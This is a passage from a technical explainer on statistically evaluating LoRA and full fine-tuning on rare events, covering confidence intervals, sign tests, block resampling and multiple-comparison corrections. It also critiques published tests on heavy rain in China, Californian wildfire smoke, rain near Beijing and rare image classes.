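| 0.1 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 |

Longer fires barely help. At a correlation of 0.5, five fires can never be worth more than ten independent hours, however long they burn.

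Neighbouring places share weather in the same way. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted 795,818 cases of record heat over land in 2022, but one heatwave can break records in many grid squares for days. They caution that their regional results depend strongly on that year's events. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) used about 366,585 high-wind samples per model, from only 12 stations.

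McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) organise *Extreme Weather Bench* by event instead, and include 98 tropical cyclones that made landfall between 2020 and 2024. They acknowledge that some kinds of event, such as major freezes, were too rare in those years for a robust comparison.

The hydrologist's ten-day gap between floods also affects the number of events. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023), a road-safety study, explains that too short a gap leaves the events dependent, while too long a gap leaves too few of them. Even ten days may be too short if the same melting snowpack causes two floods in one spring.

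### What a few events can establish

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The intervals below are exact ones, calculated from the binomial distribution:

| Events detected | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

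If researchers split ten events into 1,000 hours and treated the hours as independent, a detection rate of 80% would appear to have an interval of only 77% to 82%.

The usual normal approximation fails with so few events. For eight of ten it gives an interval of 55% to 105%, and for five of five it gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that this method and ordinary resampling both gave intervals that were too narrow. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals over exact ones, which tend to be wider than necessary. For eight of ten, the Wilson interval is 49% to 94%.

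A model can pass every trial in a test and still fail on some later events. If it fails on 1% of events, its chance of passing 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. No failures in 300 trials therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate. For n trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/n, so very rare language-model outputs are also hard to rule out. The approximation is poor for small n. After five successes in five floods, the exact limit is 45%.

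### Comparing two models on the same events

Suppose LoRA detects eight of ten floods and full fine-tuning detects six of those eight. The models differ only on the other two. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on either of those two floods, so the chance that the same model does better on both is 2 × (½)² = 0.5. This is the p-value of an exact two-sided sign test, and it gives no reason to prefer LoRA.

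For k floods that all favour one model, the p-value is 2 × (½)ᵏ. It is 0.0625 for five floods and 0.031 for six, so a unanimous result needs at least six floods to fall below 0.05. If one flood favours the other model, eight must favour the better-scoring one. The hydrologist's five floods can't give a p-value below 0.05 on this test. That doesn't show that the methods are equally good, because a test on five floods could easily miss a real difference.

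Pairing the scores flood by flood still makes the most of a small sample, because the difficulty of a flood that is hard for both models affects both scores and largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A standard test that treats the two sets of scores as independent ignores this. Gilleland, Hering and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing the Tests* that competing weather forecasts are not independent of each other, because they predict the same atmosphere, and that forecasts are also seldom independent in time.

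### Resampling whole events

Detection counts discard the size of each error, so the hydrologist should also compare scores, again over all days. McGovern and colleagues include less extreme "marginal" days in their benchmark to reveal models that forecast extremes too often. The hydrologist can proceed as follows:

1. Divide the twenty years at quiet times into five blocks, each containing one flood and the ordinary days around it.
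2. Withhold each block in turn and tune both methods on the other four, repeating every run with several random seeds.
3. Add up the threshold-weighted CRPS over all the days in the withheld block, and subtract LoRA's total from that of full fine-tuning.
4. Average the differences over seeds, draw five blocks at random with replacement, and calculate their mean difference.
5. Repeat the draw many times and take the middle 95% of the means as the interval.

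CAWCR's *Confidence intervals for verification scores* suggests starting with about 500 draws, running the whole procedure twice, and increasing the number of draws until the two intervals agree.

These invented results, in centimetres, show what the hydrologist might find. Positive numbers favour LoRA.

| | Flood A | Flood B | Flood C | Flood D | Flood E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 38 | 12 |
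| Seed 2 | 2 | 8 | −3 | 1 | 32 | 8 |
| Seed 3 | 10 | 12 | 7 | 7 | 44 | 16 |
| Mean | 6 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 38 | 12 |

If the hydrologist treated all 15 results as independent, a t-test would give a p-value of about 0.006. A t-test on the five flood averages gives 0.14, and a sign test gives 0.0625. Much of the advantage comes from Flood E, without which the mean falls from 12 to 5.5 centimetres.

Resampling the floods can also make the result look too certain. All five flood averages are positive, so every possible draw has a positive mean and the interval must exclude zero. But two equally good methods would produce five differences with the same sign one time in sixteen, or about 6% of the time, which is more than the 5% a 95% interval should allow. The differences also aren't fully independent, because any two of the tuning sets share three floods. With only five events, the hydrologist should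 publish all five differences beside any interval.

For long records with many events, forecasters usually resample blocks of consecutive days. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention* (2026) uses seven-day blocks. The Norwegian study tried blocks of 1, 3, 7 and 14 days, a good way to check whether the conclusion depends on block length. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) estimates the effective number of forecasts as N(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between successive score differences. If r is 0.8, a year of daily forecasts is equivalent to about 41 independent ones.

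### Separating seed variation from event variation

A random seed sets LoRA's starting values and the order of the training examples. In the earlier snowmelt example, one starting value determined whether LoRA raised or lowered the rain weight, but it didn't affect predictions for the tuning floods. The seed can therefore affect results on an unseen event more than it affects scores on familiar data.

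The hydrologist should report the two sources of variation separately. In the table, the seed means have a standard deviation of 4 centimetres and the flood means one of 15. Dividing by the square roots of the number of seeds (three) and the number of floods (five) gives standard errors of 2.3 and 6.6. Running fifteen seeds instead of three would reduce the seed standard error to about 1 but leave the flood standard error unchanged, because the test would still contain only five floods.

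Scores from small updates can vary much more between seeds than scores from full fine-tuning. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tuned a 60-million-parameter model to write database queries, with three seeds per method. Full fine-tuning averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, while rank-2 LoRA averaged 31.3% with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tuned Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels flipped. One seed lost no accuracy, another lost 11%, and a third collapsed.

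Some of this variation may come from the learning rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared how well LoRA and full fine-tuning classified unsafe prompts over 15 seeds. At learning rates fixed in advance, ten of the LoRA runs on one model scored below the worst full fine-tuning run. At rates the researchers selected afterwards, every LoRA run scored within one percentage point of the full fine-tuning median.

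Three seeds are enough to reveal a problem but too few to measure its size. In *AQLoRA* (2026), one method's variance appeared to be 71 times the other's after three seeds, but a fourth seed for each reduced the ratio to 1.9. Repeated runs with the same seed varied about as much as runs with different seeds, because the computations were not deterministic.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Suppose the hydrologist compares five methods with full fine-tuning at four thresholds and five lead times, which makes 100 tests. Even if no method truly differs from full fine-tuning, about five tests will have p-values below 0.05 on average.

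The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false finding below 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. With 100 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0005. On the sign test, that takes twelve floods, with the same method scoring better on all of them. Holm's method gives the same protection but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

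The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among the declared differences. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/100, then declares a difference for each of the k smallest p-values. This suits a search for methods worth testing further, while Holm's method is safer when a single false finding could lead someone to deploy the wrong model.

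Wessel and colleagues tested 420 combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time, and every one showed a difference from the physics-based ensemble after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. But all the tests used weather from the same year, so they are not 420 separate confirmations, and the correction can't make up for a lack of independent events.

The choice of score adds to the number of comparisons. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested three AI models and a physics-based one on record heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model generally did better when they scored only the records that occurred, but at longer lead times all three AI models did better on a threshold-weighted squared error that also counted false alarms. They warn that their confidence intervals assume independent scores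 and are probably too narrow.

The simplest protection is to choose one main score and one main comparison before tuning, for example LoRA against full fine-tuning for forecasts one day ahead. That test needs no correction, and the hydrologist can report the other 99 comparisons as exploratory.

### When there are too few events

Pooling floods from several rivers gives more events, but assumes that the methods differ by a similar amount on each river. CAWCR warns that pooling can mask variation. In Wessel and colleagues' results, for example, the AI model WeatherGen improved on the physics-based ensemble by 21% for record heat worldwide, three days ahead, but by only 1–2% in Australia. If one storm floods several rivers, those floods count as one event. If some rivers flood more often than others, a model can seem skilful just by recognising which river it is forecasting. Measuring skill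 on each river against that river's long-run flood frequency before averaging prevents this.

Lower thresholds also supply more events. The hydrologist could compare the methods at 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 metres and see whether LoRA's advantage grows or shrinks. Extending that trend to higher levels assumes that it continues, an assumption that failed for the cyclone models trained without strong storms. The thresholds also aren't independent tests, since every flood above four metres is also above three.

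A simulator can generate an almost unlimited number of events. At the river's rate of five floods in twenty years, 10,000 simulated years would contain about 2,500. But the simulator has to reproduce the relation between weather and river level in extreme conditions. If it doesn't, more simulated floods will give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A model pretrained on output from the same simulator would also have an unfair advantage.

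An extreme-value model extrapolates from the observed floods with a mathematical curve. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution. For a flood above four metres, it gives the probability that the crest exceeds 4 + x metres as

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical excess and ξ the weight of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). The theory assumes independent observations, so *A lightweight framework for characterising extreme precipitation events in climate ensembles* (2026) keeps only the highest value from each cluster. It also assumes that the same curve holds beyond the data. With σ at 0.8 metres and one flood every four years, small changes in ξ have very large effects:

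| ξ | Chance that a flood exceeds 7.5 m | Average time between such floods |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.003% | 131,000 years |
| 0 | 1.3% | 320 years |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 93 years |

Five floods are too few to distinguish these cases. The standard large-sample formula gives ξ a standard error of about 0.45, which is optimistic for so few events. In addition, a curve fitted to river levels estimates only how often a 7.5-metre crest will occur. To estimate how badly a tuned model might miss one, the hydrologist would have to fit the curve to forecast errors, which also requires many independent floods.

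## Reading the results on heavy rain and wildfire smoke

Researchers have tested PEFT directly on heavy rain and wildfire smoke, with far more data than the hydrologist has. Cao and colleagues scored a full year of rainfall over China, and Huang and colleagues used nearly 278,000 forecast windows from Californian fires. Both tests contain fewer independent events than those quantities suggest. Only the rainfall test includes full fine-tuning. It has no untouched model for comparison, as the smoke test does, because its pretrained model doesn't output rain.

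### A year of rainfall over China

Cao and colleagues adapted Aurora, a weather model with 1.3 billion parameters, to forecast six-hour rainfall totals 12, 24 and 36 hours ahead. They tuned it on data from 2010–2019 and tested it on data from 2020. Their method, WeatherPEFT, trains a selected share of the existing parameters and adds learned prompts. The results are SEEPS scores, which measure how well a model separates dry weather, light rain and heavy rain (lower is better). The parameter counts cover only the main body of each model.

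| Method | Trained parameters | 12 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | none | 0.695 | 0.720 | 0.855 |
| Linear probe | none in the main body | 0.581 | 0.720 | 0.790 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 3.6 million | 0.495 | 0.634 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, rank 160 | 57.8 million | 0.449 | 0.590 | 0.681 |
| U-Net trained from scratch | 19.9 million | 0.467 | 0.591 | 0.685 |
| Aurora trained from scratch | 1,240 million | 0.470 | 0.578 | 0.660 |
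| WeatherPEFT, small | 3.4 million | 0.368 | 0.515 | 0.615 |
| WeatherPEFT, large | 52.4 million | 0.302 | 0.437 | 0.526 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1,247 million | 0.304 | 0.452 | 0.542 |

At 12 hours, the larger LoRA's error score is 48% higher than full fine-tuning's. WeatherPEFT and full fine-tuning differ by only 0.002, which is not evidence that either is better, because each has only one reported score. WeatherPEFT's lead at the longer times is about 0.015.

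Pretraining clearly helped. Aurora scored 0.304 when fully fine-tuned from the pretrained weights and 0.470 when trained from random ones. LoRA gained little of that benefit. At 24 and 36 hours, it did slightly worse than Aurora trained from scratch and about as well as the U-Net, a much smaller network with no pretraining.

A lack of trainable parameters doesn't explain LoRA's worse score. The small version of WeatherPEFT scored 0.368 with fewer parameters than rank-8 LoRA, which scored 0.495. Either LoRA's kind of update is poorly suited to this task, or the researchers chose poor settings for LoRA.

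### An erratic baseline

Cao and colleagues tried five ranks to rule out poor settings:

| LoRA rank | 8 | 64 | 128 | 160 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEPS at 12 hours | 0.495 | 0.479 | 0.491 | 0.449 | 0.495 |

The WeatherPEFT paper concludes that LoRA is insensitive to its number of parameters, and that WeatherPEFT's advantage comes from its design rather than from poor tuning of LoRA. The scores don't support the first claim very well. LoRA at rank 160 beat rank 128 by 0.042 and rank 256 by 0.046, with no trend on either side. Every rank was tested on the same year, so differences in the weather can't explain these gaps. WeatherPEFT's score, by comparison, improved steadily from 0.368 to 0.302 as the share of selected parameters rose from 0.1% to 4%.

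With one run per rank, we can't tell whether LoRA's irregular scores come from unstable training or from ordinary variation between random seeds. But LoRA's best score is 0.145 worse than full fine-tuning, and its five scores have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so random variation of that size is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A poorly chosen learning rate could explain the LoRA results, because it would affect all five ranks. Cao and colleagues list one rate for the rainfall task, 0.003, and describe a single training setup for all models, although LoRA usually needs a much higher rate than full fine-tuning. Testing several learning rates at a single rank would have been a better check than varying only the rank.

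Results on a second weather model, Prithvi-WxC, add to the doubt. LoRA trained 86 million of its 2.3 billion parameters. At 12 hours, LoRA scored 0.647 (lower is better), compared with 0.398 for full fine-tuning, 0.405 for WeatherPEFT and 0.435 for the same network trained from scratch. At 24 hours, LoRA scored 0.760, worse than the 0.720 for persistence, which repeats the last observation. The training is the first thing to suspect when a model tuned on ten years of data does worse than persistence. Cao and colleagues instead take the result as proof that weather models need a specialised method.

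WeatherPEFT matched full fine-tuning on the rainfall task, which shows that small updates can do so. The results are much weaker evidence of how well LoRA could perform.

### One flood at two thresholds

For their extreme-weather test, Cao and colleagues used the record floods that China's summer rains caused in 2020. They started one forecast at 12:00 UTC on 1 July and calculated threat scores (higher is better) at two rainfall thresholds, each location's median and 75th percentile for June and July.

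| Hours ahead | Threshold | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 160 | LoRA as a share of full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Median | 0.64 | 0.58 | 91% |
| 12 | 75th percentile | 0.50 | 0.37 | 74% |
| 24 | Median | 0.70 | 0.68 | 97% |
| 24 | 75th percentile | 0.45 | 0.34 | 76% |
| 36 | Median | 0.57 | 0.52 | 91% |
| 36 | 75th percentile | 0.34 | 0.26 | 76% |

LoRA kept at least 91% of full fine-tuning's score at the median but only about three quarters of it at the higher threshold. At every lead time, two other small-update methods, DoRA and AdaptFormer, also lost more at the higher threshold than at the median. WeatherPEFT matched or slightly exceeded full fine-tuning throughout.

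Part of the drop in LoRA's threat score relative to full fine-tuning's would appear even if LoRA did not get relatively worse as rain got heavier. As events become less common, threat scores fall faster for a model with more false alarms. Suppose half of all grid squares exceed the median and a quarter exceed the higher threshold. Suppose also that both models detect 80% of events, but full fine-tuning gives a false alarm in 25% of the other squares and LoRA in 38%. At the median, their threat scores are 0.64 and 0.58, matching the reported scores. With the same detection and false-alarm rates at the higher threshold, the scores become 0.46 and 0.37, and LoRA's score drops from 91% to 82% of full fine-tuning's. In this example, rarity alone produces about half of the observed drop to 74%.

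SEEPS is another way to check whether the flood was especially hard for LoRA. During the flood forecast, LoRA's score was worse than full fine-tuning's by 0.15 at 12 hours, 0.19 at 24 and 0.15 at 36. Over all of 2020, the gaps were 0.145, 0.138 and 0.139. Only the 24-hour gap was noticeably larger during the flood, so LoRA's problem seems to be mostly with rainfall in general.

The sample is also a single event. The forecast covers 57,600 grid squares, but they share one weather pattern, and the three lead times follow that pattern over a day and a half. All the rows in the table could change together if the forecast started a week later.

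The thresholds are also modest. At each place, about a quarter of the six-hour periods in June and July, or roughly 61 a year, exceed the 75th percentile. In a desert where rain falls in fewer than a quarter of periods, the 75th percentile is zero, so any rain counts as an event. For comparison, the hydrologist's river is in flood on 0.4% of days.

Cao and colleagues calculated the thresholds from 2010 to 2020, so data from the test year, 2020, partly determined what counted as an event in that year. The effect is probably small, because 2020 is only one of eleven years and the same thresholds apply to every method.

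### Smoke from withheld fires

The smoke test has many more events. Huang and colleagues matched each of 1,375 Californian fires from 2013 to 2025 with its nearest air monitor and kept 891 sequences with at least 72 consecutive hourly readings of PM2.5, particles up to 2.5 micrometres across. They split the sequences into five groups, or folds, and tested on each after training on the other four. Every model forecast the next 6, 12 and 24 hours from the previous 48 hours of readings, without wind, weather or fire data.

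They applied LoRA to Chronos-2 and Time-MoE, two models pretrained on large, mixed collections of time series. For comparison, they trained small recurrent networks from scratch. These networks read a series one step at a time. The best of them was a BiLSTM, which reads the 48 hours forwards and backwards. Its published dimensions imply about 140,000 parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2.

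The table shows averages over the folds and the three forecast lengths. Errors are in micrograms per cubic metre. A higher exceedance F1 is better. For this score, a window counts as an event if any hour in it crosses the threshold. The thresholds are US air-quality limits, from "unhealthy for sensitive groups" at 35.5 to "hazardous" at 225.5.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error | F1 at 35.5 | F1 at 55.5 | F1 at 125.5 | F1 at 225.5 |
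|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 6.44 | 16.23 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 0.613 | 0.489 |
| Chronos-2, untouched | 5.61 | 23.45 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 0.666 | 0.537 |
| Chronos-2 with LoRA | 5.43 | 15.67 | 0.623 | 0.677 | 0.648 | 0.511 |
| Time-MoE, untouched | 5.92 | 14.95 | 0.618 | 0.651 | 0.588 | 0.468 |
| Time-MoE with LoRA | 5.49 | 14.07 | 0.619 | 0.663 | 0.618 | 0.486 |
| BiLSTM from scratch | 5.16 | 12.58 | 0.648 | 0.708 | 0.714 | 0.626 |

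LoRA reduced both kinds of error for both pretrained models. Chronos-2's root-mean-square error changed the most, falling by a third. Before fine-tuning, Chronos-2 had occasionally made enormous errors, concentrated in some folds, and LoRA removed most of them.

But Chronos-2's F1 fell at all four thresholds, from 0.537 to 0.511 at the hazardous level. Time-MoE's F1 rose at all four, though at the hazardous level it was still slightly below persistence. The four thresholds aren't independent tests, and Huang and colleagues don't report how much F1 varied between folds, so it is unclear whether a change of 0.026 is more than chance.

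The paper's advice to forecasters doesn't fully match these scores. It recommends against using pretrained models without fine-tuning for hazardous-smoke alarms, but Chronos-2 detected hazardous smoke better before tuning than after. It also suggests a LoRA-tuned model for places with no local data, but the test didn't withhold whole monitors, one of which serves 84 fires, so the results provide no direct evidence about new places.

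### Why the small network did better

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the ordering. First, the small networks learned only from fire-season smoke, including its sudden onsets and repeated peaks, while the pretraining data contained very few series with values above 500. They argue that the pretrained models therefore forecast values closer to typical levels and miss the peaks. Second, they argue that general pretraining doesn't make a model stable when the data have a long upper tail. They think LoRA mostly corrected the scale of the forecasts and didn't teach the models how smoke changes from hour to hour.

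This is plausible, but they did not test it. Chronos-2 rescales each series before processing it, so a reading of 500 isn't unfamiliar in itself, but a jump to fifty times the level of the past two days might be. Models that weren't pretrained also underestimated peaks. In a withheld fire that reached about 956 micrograms, the models in general increasingly underestimated the sharpest peaks at 24 hours.

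A simpler explanation is the amount of training. Chronos-2's LoRA run had 500 steps of 256 windows, or 128,000 windows. Four folds contain about 222,000, so the run made little more than half a pass through the available data. Its learning rate was also low for LoRA, at 0.00001. But the small networks trained until their results stopped improving.

Time-MoE's LoRA run had a different handicap. It trained the model to predict the next hour from true past readings, but in a 24-hour forecast the model must build on its own predictions, including their errors. The run also changed only two of the matrices in each attention layer, which tends to weaken LoRA. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they used a fixed tuning budget and leave larger ones to future work.

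The small networks also tend to forecast the mean, because they are trained on squared error, while Chronos-2's single forecast is the median. Smoke levels have a long upper tail, so the mean is usually higher than the median and crosses a warning threshold more often. This could give the BiLSTM an advantage on F1 and root-mean-square error, but it can't explain the BiLSTM's lower mean absolute error, since that score favours the median.

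When F1 is about 0.51, a model can raise it by issuing a warning whenever the chance of an event exceeds about 26%. Chronos-2's median crosses the threshold only if the chance for some particular hour is above 50%, so the model gives no warning in many windows where one would help. Chronos-2 also outputs other quantiles. Choosing one of them on the training fires would show whether LoRA reduced the model's ability to recognise dangerous smoke or only made its median less likely to cross the threshold.

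### The same hours in different folds

Huang and colleagues assigned whole fire sequences to folds before cutting them into windows, so neighbouring windows from one fire stay in the same fold. Two fires that burn near the same monitor at the same time can still end up in different folds.

Suppose fire A burns for sixty days, and fire B starts on day 20 and burns for five days. If both have the same nearest monitor, all 120 hourly readings for B also appear in A's sequence. If fires are randomly assigned to five folds, there is an 80% chance that A and B end up in different ones. In that case, when B is tested as an "unseen" fire, every reading the model has to predict is already in the training data as part of A's sequence.

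According to the published totals, the monitors made 650,091 distinct hourly measurements, which became 1,726,019 records after Huang and colleagues matched them to fires. A sequence of L hours gives about (L − 72)/6 + 1 windows, so 277,866 windows from 891 sequences require about 1.73 million hours. Almost all of the duplicated records are therefore in the sequences used for testing, and each measurement appears in 2.7 sequences on average.

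At most 650,091 of those records can be the only copy of their measurement, so at least 62% have a copy in another sequence. With random assignment, at least 80% of these would have a copy in a different fold. Roughly half the hours in a typical test fold, and possibly more, would then also be in the training folds. Huang and colleagues don't mention keeping overlapping fires in the same fold. If they didn't keep them together, the test doesn't fully measure performance on unseen fires.

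Untuned models gain nothing from the overlap, because they never trained on these data. The BiLSTM could gain the most, because it trained for longer than the LoRA models, although a network that small can't memorise much. Some of its lead over the pretrained models may therefore come from test hours it saw in training. The overlap also makes the fall in Chronos-2's F1 after tuning more surprising, since many of the test hours were probably in the tuning data.

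To fix the split, the researchers could link any two sequences that share a monitor and at least one hour, and assign each linked group to a single fold. Smoke from a large fire reaches several monitors at once, so a stricter split would keep all sequences from the same smoke episode in one fold. If the BiLSTM still did better than the LoRA models with the new split, the result would be much more convincing.

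### Turning LoRA up and down near Beijing

A third test examines how LoRA affects a physics-based rain forecast. In *LoRA Adaptation Strength in Aurora-WRF*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tuned Aurora on the summers of 2020 and 2021 and used 2022 to choose which version to keep. Aurora then supplied the large-scale weather to WRF, a regional physics-based model, which calculated rain around Beijing in 2023. They defined an event as at least 50 millimetres of rain in 24 hours, a much higher threshold than the 75th percentile of six-hour totals.

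After training, they multiplied the LoRA correction BA by a strength between 0 and 1, which amounts to averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. They also ran WRF with weather from GFS, a physics-based global model.

| Source of large-scale weather | Threat score | Events detected | Warnings that were wrong | Forecast events ÷ observed events | Mean squared error (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
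| Aurora, untouched | 0.216 | 41% | 73% | 1.51 | 302 |
| LoRA at strength 0.25 | 0.202 | 33% | 75% | 1.33 | 297 |
| LoRA at strength 0.5 | 0.192 | 31% | 73% | 1.13 | 233 |
| LoRA at strength 0.75 | 0.182 | 29% | 72% | 1.02 | 210 |
| LoRA at full strength | 0.180 | 33% | 80% | 1.65 | 275 |
| GFS | 0.144 | 22% | 76% | 0.90 | 168 |

At strength 0.75, squared error was 31% lower than with the untouched model, and the forecasts contained almost the right total amount of heavy rain. The threat score still fell from 0.216 to 0.182. LoRA made WRF forecast heavy rain less often, without making it much better at putting the rain in the right place. The number of heavy-rain forecasts dropped by 32% and the number of correct ones by 29%, so the share of heavy-rain forecasts that were wrong hardly changed.

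That change can lower squared error. If a storm misses its forecast location by one grid square, the forecast has a large error where the rain fell and another where it was forecast. Forecasting less rain reduces the second error. GFS had the lowest squared error of all six and also detected the fewest events.

Chronos-2 also reduced squared error but got worse at detecting events, as did the frozen FourCastNet with a trained correction in *TailWeather*. Time-MoE improved on both, so lower error doesn't always come with worse detection. But the two occur together often enough that a fall in average or squared error shouldn't count as evidence of better warnings.

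The Beijing result depends on very few storms. Liu and Zhang used 17 forecast start dates, five of which they selected because heavy rain followed. Only nine of the 17 contained any event. The forecast from 30 July accounts for 47% of all the heavy-rain cases, and the one from 20 July for another 20%. They ran the LoRA training only once. Liu and Zhang call the dates diagnostic cases rather than an untouched final test, because they had examined them repeatedly during development.

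LoRA's training also never used the rain that WRF produced. Its training target was Aurora's own output, such as wind, temperature and humidity, with extra weight on rainy areas. A small improvement in those fields can still lead WRF to put a storm in the wrong place, so the lower threat score may be due as much to the connection between the two models as to LoRA. Without a fully fine-tuned Aurora for comparison, we cannot know whether a larger update would have had the same effect.

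Liu and Zhang also can't rule out that Aurora's pretraining data included the test year, and the same doubt applies to the test over China. Aurora has no rain output before tuning, but it could have learned the winds and humidity of a particular storm.

### Which kinds of rarity the tests cover

These tests mainly cover the first two of the three situations that papers call rare: events that are scarce in the tuning data and unseen events of a familiar size.

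| Test | Scarce in the tuning data? | Unseen event? | Beyond-range event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues: rainfall in 2020 | No, "heavy" covers a third of wet periods | Yes, but mostly ordinary weather | No |
| Cao and colleagues: July 2020 flood | No, a quarter of periods exceed the higher threshold | Yes, one event | Not scored separately |
| Huang and colleagues: wildfire smoke | Yes, 0.28% of hours are hazardous | Intended, but many test hours probably also appear in training | No |
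| Liu and Zhang: rain near Beijing | Probably, under 2% of cases even on the selected dates | Yes, but two forecasts supply most cases | Not scored separately |

The 2020 floods broke records, so some places may have had more rain than in any of the tuning years. The threat score can't show how the models handled those places, because rain just above the 75th percentile counts the same as record rain. The same applies to the 50-millimetre threshold near Beijing, where the largest 24-hour total in the test was 253 millimetres.

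For the smoke test, Huang and colleagues sorted the sequences by peak smoke level and spread each level evenly across the folds, so the average peak in every fold was between 128 and 147 micrograms. This makes the folds fair to compare, but it also means that few test fires are more severe than any in the training data. The main exception is the fold with the highest reading, 1,249 micrograms, and even that reading may have a copy in another fold.

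The smoke data could support a real test beyond the range of the tuning data. Huang and colleagues would withhold the fifth of sequences with the highest peaks (about 178) and any others that share an hour with them. As a control, they would train a second set of models on the same amount of data with severe fires included. Adding full fine-tuning to both sets would show whether keeping the updates small makes any difference when the smoke is worse than anything in the tuning data.

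## Testing rare classes and rare outputs of language models

Researchers can rank rain and smoke events by physical size. Bird photographs and chatbot answers have no such scale, but some are still rare. Some species appear in only a handful of training photographs, and some answers come up once in a million conversations. Image researchers have compared full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning on rare classes in detail. Rare answers are harder to study because ordinary testing may never produce one.

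### Classes with only a few images

In long-tailed image recognition, a few classes have most of the training images. ImageNet-LT, a cut-down version of ImageNet, has 1,280 images of its most common class and five of its rarest. Places-LT, a collection of scenes, has between five and 4,980 images per class. Researchers train models on these uneven sets and test them on an equal number of images from each class. They report accuracy separately for common classes, with more than 100 training images, and rare ones, with fewer than 20.

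Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, found that full fine-tuning of CLIP improved accuracy on common classes but made it much worse on rare ones. Shi, Wei and Li (2025), in *LIFT+*, corrected mistakes in the code, reran the experiments and found the same pattern (accuracy in percent):

| Method | ImageNet-LT, common | ImageNet-LT, rare | Places-LT, common | Places-LT, rare |
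|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, untouched | 69.0 | 67.2 | 37.5 | 45.9 |
| Linear probe | 77.9 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 47.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3 | 51.9 | 51.9 | 35.0 |
| Small arbitrary share of parameters | 80.9 | 72.5 | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| LoRA | 80.4 | 73.9 | 51.4 | 50.9 |

On ImageNet-LT, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 0.9 points on common classes but lost to it by 22 on rare ones. Full fine-tuning also made CLIP worse at recognising rare classes than it was before tuning. Over all classes, LoRA led by only 4.7 points, so the overall score hid most of the gap on rare classes.

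A poor learning rate is an unlikely cause, because Shi and colleagues tried six rates for full fine-tuning and only one for the lightweight methods. They didn't try averaging the fine-tuned and original weights, which put full fine-tuning ahead in Mai and colleagues' CLIP experiment.

Light tuning alone didn't protect the rare classes. Every tuned model in the table used a logit-adjusted loss, which adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training images to that class's score during training. This raises the score of a class with 1,280 images by ln(1,280/5), or about 5.5, relative to a class with five. To classify the rare images correctly in training, the network has to score their classes high enough to offset that difference. The adjustment is dropped at test time, so the network no longer favours common classes just because they are common.

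AdaptFormer, one of the light methods, scored 86.0% on common ImageNet-LT classes and 43.3% on rare ones when trained with an ordinary loss. With the adjusted loss, it scored 81.0% and 73.4%. The adjusted loss raised rare-class accuracy by 30 points, more than the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues took the output layer's starting weights from CLIP's encoding of the class names. Replacing those weights with random values lowered rare-class accuracy from 73.4% to 64.4%.

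### Why full fine-tuning lost the rare classes

Shi and colleagues trace the loss to how images of one class spread out in the network's features. Full fine-tuning pulled the training images of a rare class into a tight cluster, but new images of that class stayed spread out, so the classifier treated many of them as unlikely members of the class.

Suppose a single feature describes a rare class, and its values are normally distributed around the same centre with a standard deviation of 1 in the training images and 2 in new images. A classifier that estimates the spread from the training images will give a new image three units from the centre about one fifteenth of the correct probability density, so it can easily assign the image to a nearby common class.

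Their proof shows that the logit-adjusted loss no longer balances the classes when this happens, because the loss assumes that training and test images of a class follow the same distribution. It doesn't prove that full fine-tuning causes the mismatch. For that, they rely on plots of the features, and on a comparison of training and test accuracy on rare classes in the original experiments:

| Dataset and method | Training images | Test images | Gap |
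|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT, full fine-tuning | 72.8 | 52.1 | 20.7 |
| ImageNet-LT, light tuning | 88.9 | 71.5 | 17.4 |
| Places-LT, full fine-tuning | 66.8 | 35.3 | 31.5 |
| Places-LT, light tuning | 71.1 | 50.5 | 20.6 |

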